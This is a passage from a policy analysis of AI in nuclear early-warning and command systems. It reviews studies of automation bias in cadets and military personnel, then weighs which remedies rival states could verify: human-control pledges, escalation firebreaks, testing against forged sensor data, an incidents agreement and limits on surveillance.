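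The evidence for this curve is modest. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these rates do not directly measure automation bias. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, which makes the estimate for the most knowledgeable people uncertain. The main models, which included factors such as age, education and the difficulty of the task, explained at most 2 per cent of the variation in who changed their answers.

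Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed that advice in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

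They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, but this figure looks inflated. The cadets' result covers 516 rounds, about the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). In many of those rounds, the AI must have agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept a correct first answer seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The study is therefore better evidence about overtrust than about undertrust.

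Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of overtrust, but the two groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. The experiment also could not measure whether people overlook something because the software has not flagged it. A warning officer could make that mistake, as well as the mistake of believing a false alarm.

Experienced personnel may be more likely to distrust AI. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the software, particularly when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained its recommendations reduced this distrust, which helps only if the recommendations are good.

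People may become more cautious as the stakes rise. That would be reassuring in the case of a nuclear warning, but an officer who thinks waiting could also be catastrophic may react differently from one who can simply cancel a strike.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, this and related research shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about its use and oversight. *AI nuclear integration*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports experiments on automation bias in nuclear decisions, but one of them used language models as participants.

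None of these experiments tested nuclear crews at work, and direct public evidence about such crews is scarce. Crews follow procedures and can consult colleagues. They also spend many uneventful shifts with the same system, which a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce.

### Which remedies can rivals verify?

*Human-control pledges.* France, Britain, the United States and China have all said they will not let AI take over key decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz does not list Russia among the states that have made this commitment. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions or means of holding each other to account. Even if a president personally ordered a launch, software could have identified the threat and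 written the options.

A rival cannot verify a state's pledge to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons. An inspector might see an officer at a console but could not tell whether that officer would overrule the software. States may honor the pledge anyway, since most leaders want to keep control of their weapons. Horowitz warns that states with less confidence in their second strike may be less willing to sign, even though they most need the commitment.

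Kimball also wants automatic blocks, or "firebreaks", in command systems to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. Domestic auditors with security clearances could check these blocks, but governments would be reluctant to let a rival inspect them. Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use their September summit to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Such talks could at least produce shared definitions.

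*Testing against deception.* A state can test its warning system against forged data without an agreement. Testers can feed forged radar tracks or satellite images into a copy of the system and see whether the software and its operators detect them. A commander who wants to be 95 per cent confident that crews accept fewer than one in 20 forgeries needs 59 independent drills without a failure. The results would have to stay secret because they would show an enemy which forgeries work. A rival therefore can't verify the results, but it still benefits from the testing.

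Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Cold War agreement that reduced the danger of misunderstandings between American and Soviet ships. States would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. Rivals could often verify that an incident had happened, such as a drone entering their waters, but not easily that software had caused it, and a state might describe a deliberate probe as an accident. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

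Limits on surveillance would be the most direct remedy for the fear of losing retaliatory forces. Two states could agree to keep attack submarines and seabed sensors away from each other's missile submarine bases, or to limit the number of radar satellites that can follow vehicles. Satellites are easy to count, but their ability to track launchers is harder to judge. A state could check for sensors near its own ports, but it might not find a quiet submarine. It could not verify limits on the software that analyses sensor data. A strict limit on satellites would also make arms control treaties harder to verify.

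A state can protect its weapons from attack without making its rival's more vulnerable. CSIS suggests better protection for American bombers and interceptors that could defend only a small area around American missile silos. These would not stop Chinese missiles aimed at American cities, and Chinese satellites could at least confirm where new interceptors and hangars were. China could also build hangars and strengthen the guard around its own launchers without making them quicker to fire.
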